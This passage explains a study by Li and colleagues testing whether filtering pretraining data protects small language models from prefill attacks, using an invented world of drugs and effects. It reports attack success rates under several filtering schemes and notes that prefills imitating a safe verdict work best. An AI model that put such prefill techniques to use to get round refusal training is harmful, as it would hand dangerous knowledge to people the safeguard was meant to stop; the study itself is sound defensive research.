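Developers can also protect a model by leaving dangerous material out of its pretraining data, since a prefill can get a model to answer but can't supply knowledge it never acquired. Li and colleagues tested how well this works in an invented world of drugs and health effects, where they controlled every fact given to a small model.

Some sentences in this world go from a drug to its effect, and others from an effect to a drug that causes it. Only naming a drug that causes a dangerous effect counts as harmful. The reverse question, whether a given drug is dangerous, is a normal one for a patient to ask. Li and colleagues trained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of the text, taught them to refuse harmful questions, then tried two very short prefills and reported the results for whichever worked better.

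Filtering out every harmful sentence still left a success rate of 30.6%. The model had learned from harmless sentences that a certain drug causes heart failure, and from safe examples how to reverse such facts, so it could answer a harmful question whose answer was not in its training text. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings was less effective, leaving a rate of 43.0%.

Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the success rate close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of this loss comes from the test's design, since some permitted questions are about dangerous side effects and the removal had deleted those facts. Still, a real developer would face a similar choice, because the knowledge that helps a doctor avoid a dangerous combination also helps someone who wants to cause one.

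Adding verdicts to the filtered text cut the success rate to 7.6% and kept accuracy at 75.0%. Pretraining mattered more here than for the larger model, since adding verdicts only in fine-tuning left the success rate at 44.2%. The more successful of the two prefills imitated a safe verdict. The other, an ordinary word, worked only 3.6% of the time. This suggests that the verdicts are a weak point when the user can write them.

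The experiment shows that filtering can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Reversing one fact is easy, but a working procedure for making a weapon may need many facts that a model can't reconstruct from what remains after filtering. The verdicts also leave the knowledge in the model, so anyone who removes its habit of producing verdicts can still get that knowledge.
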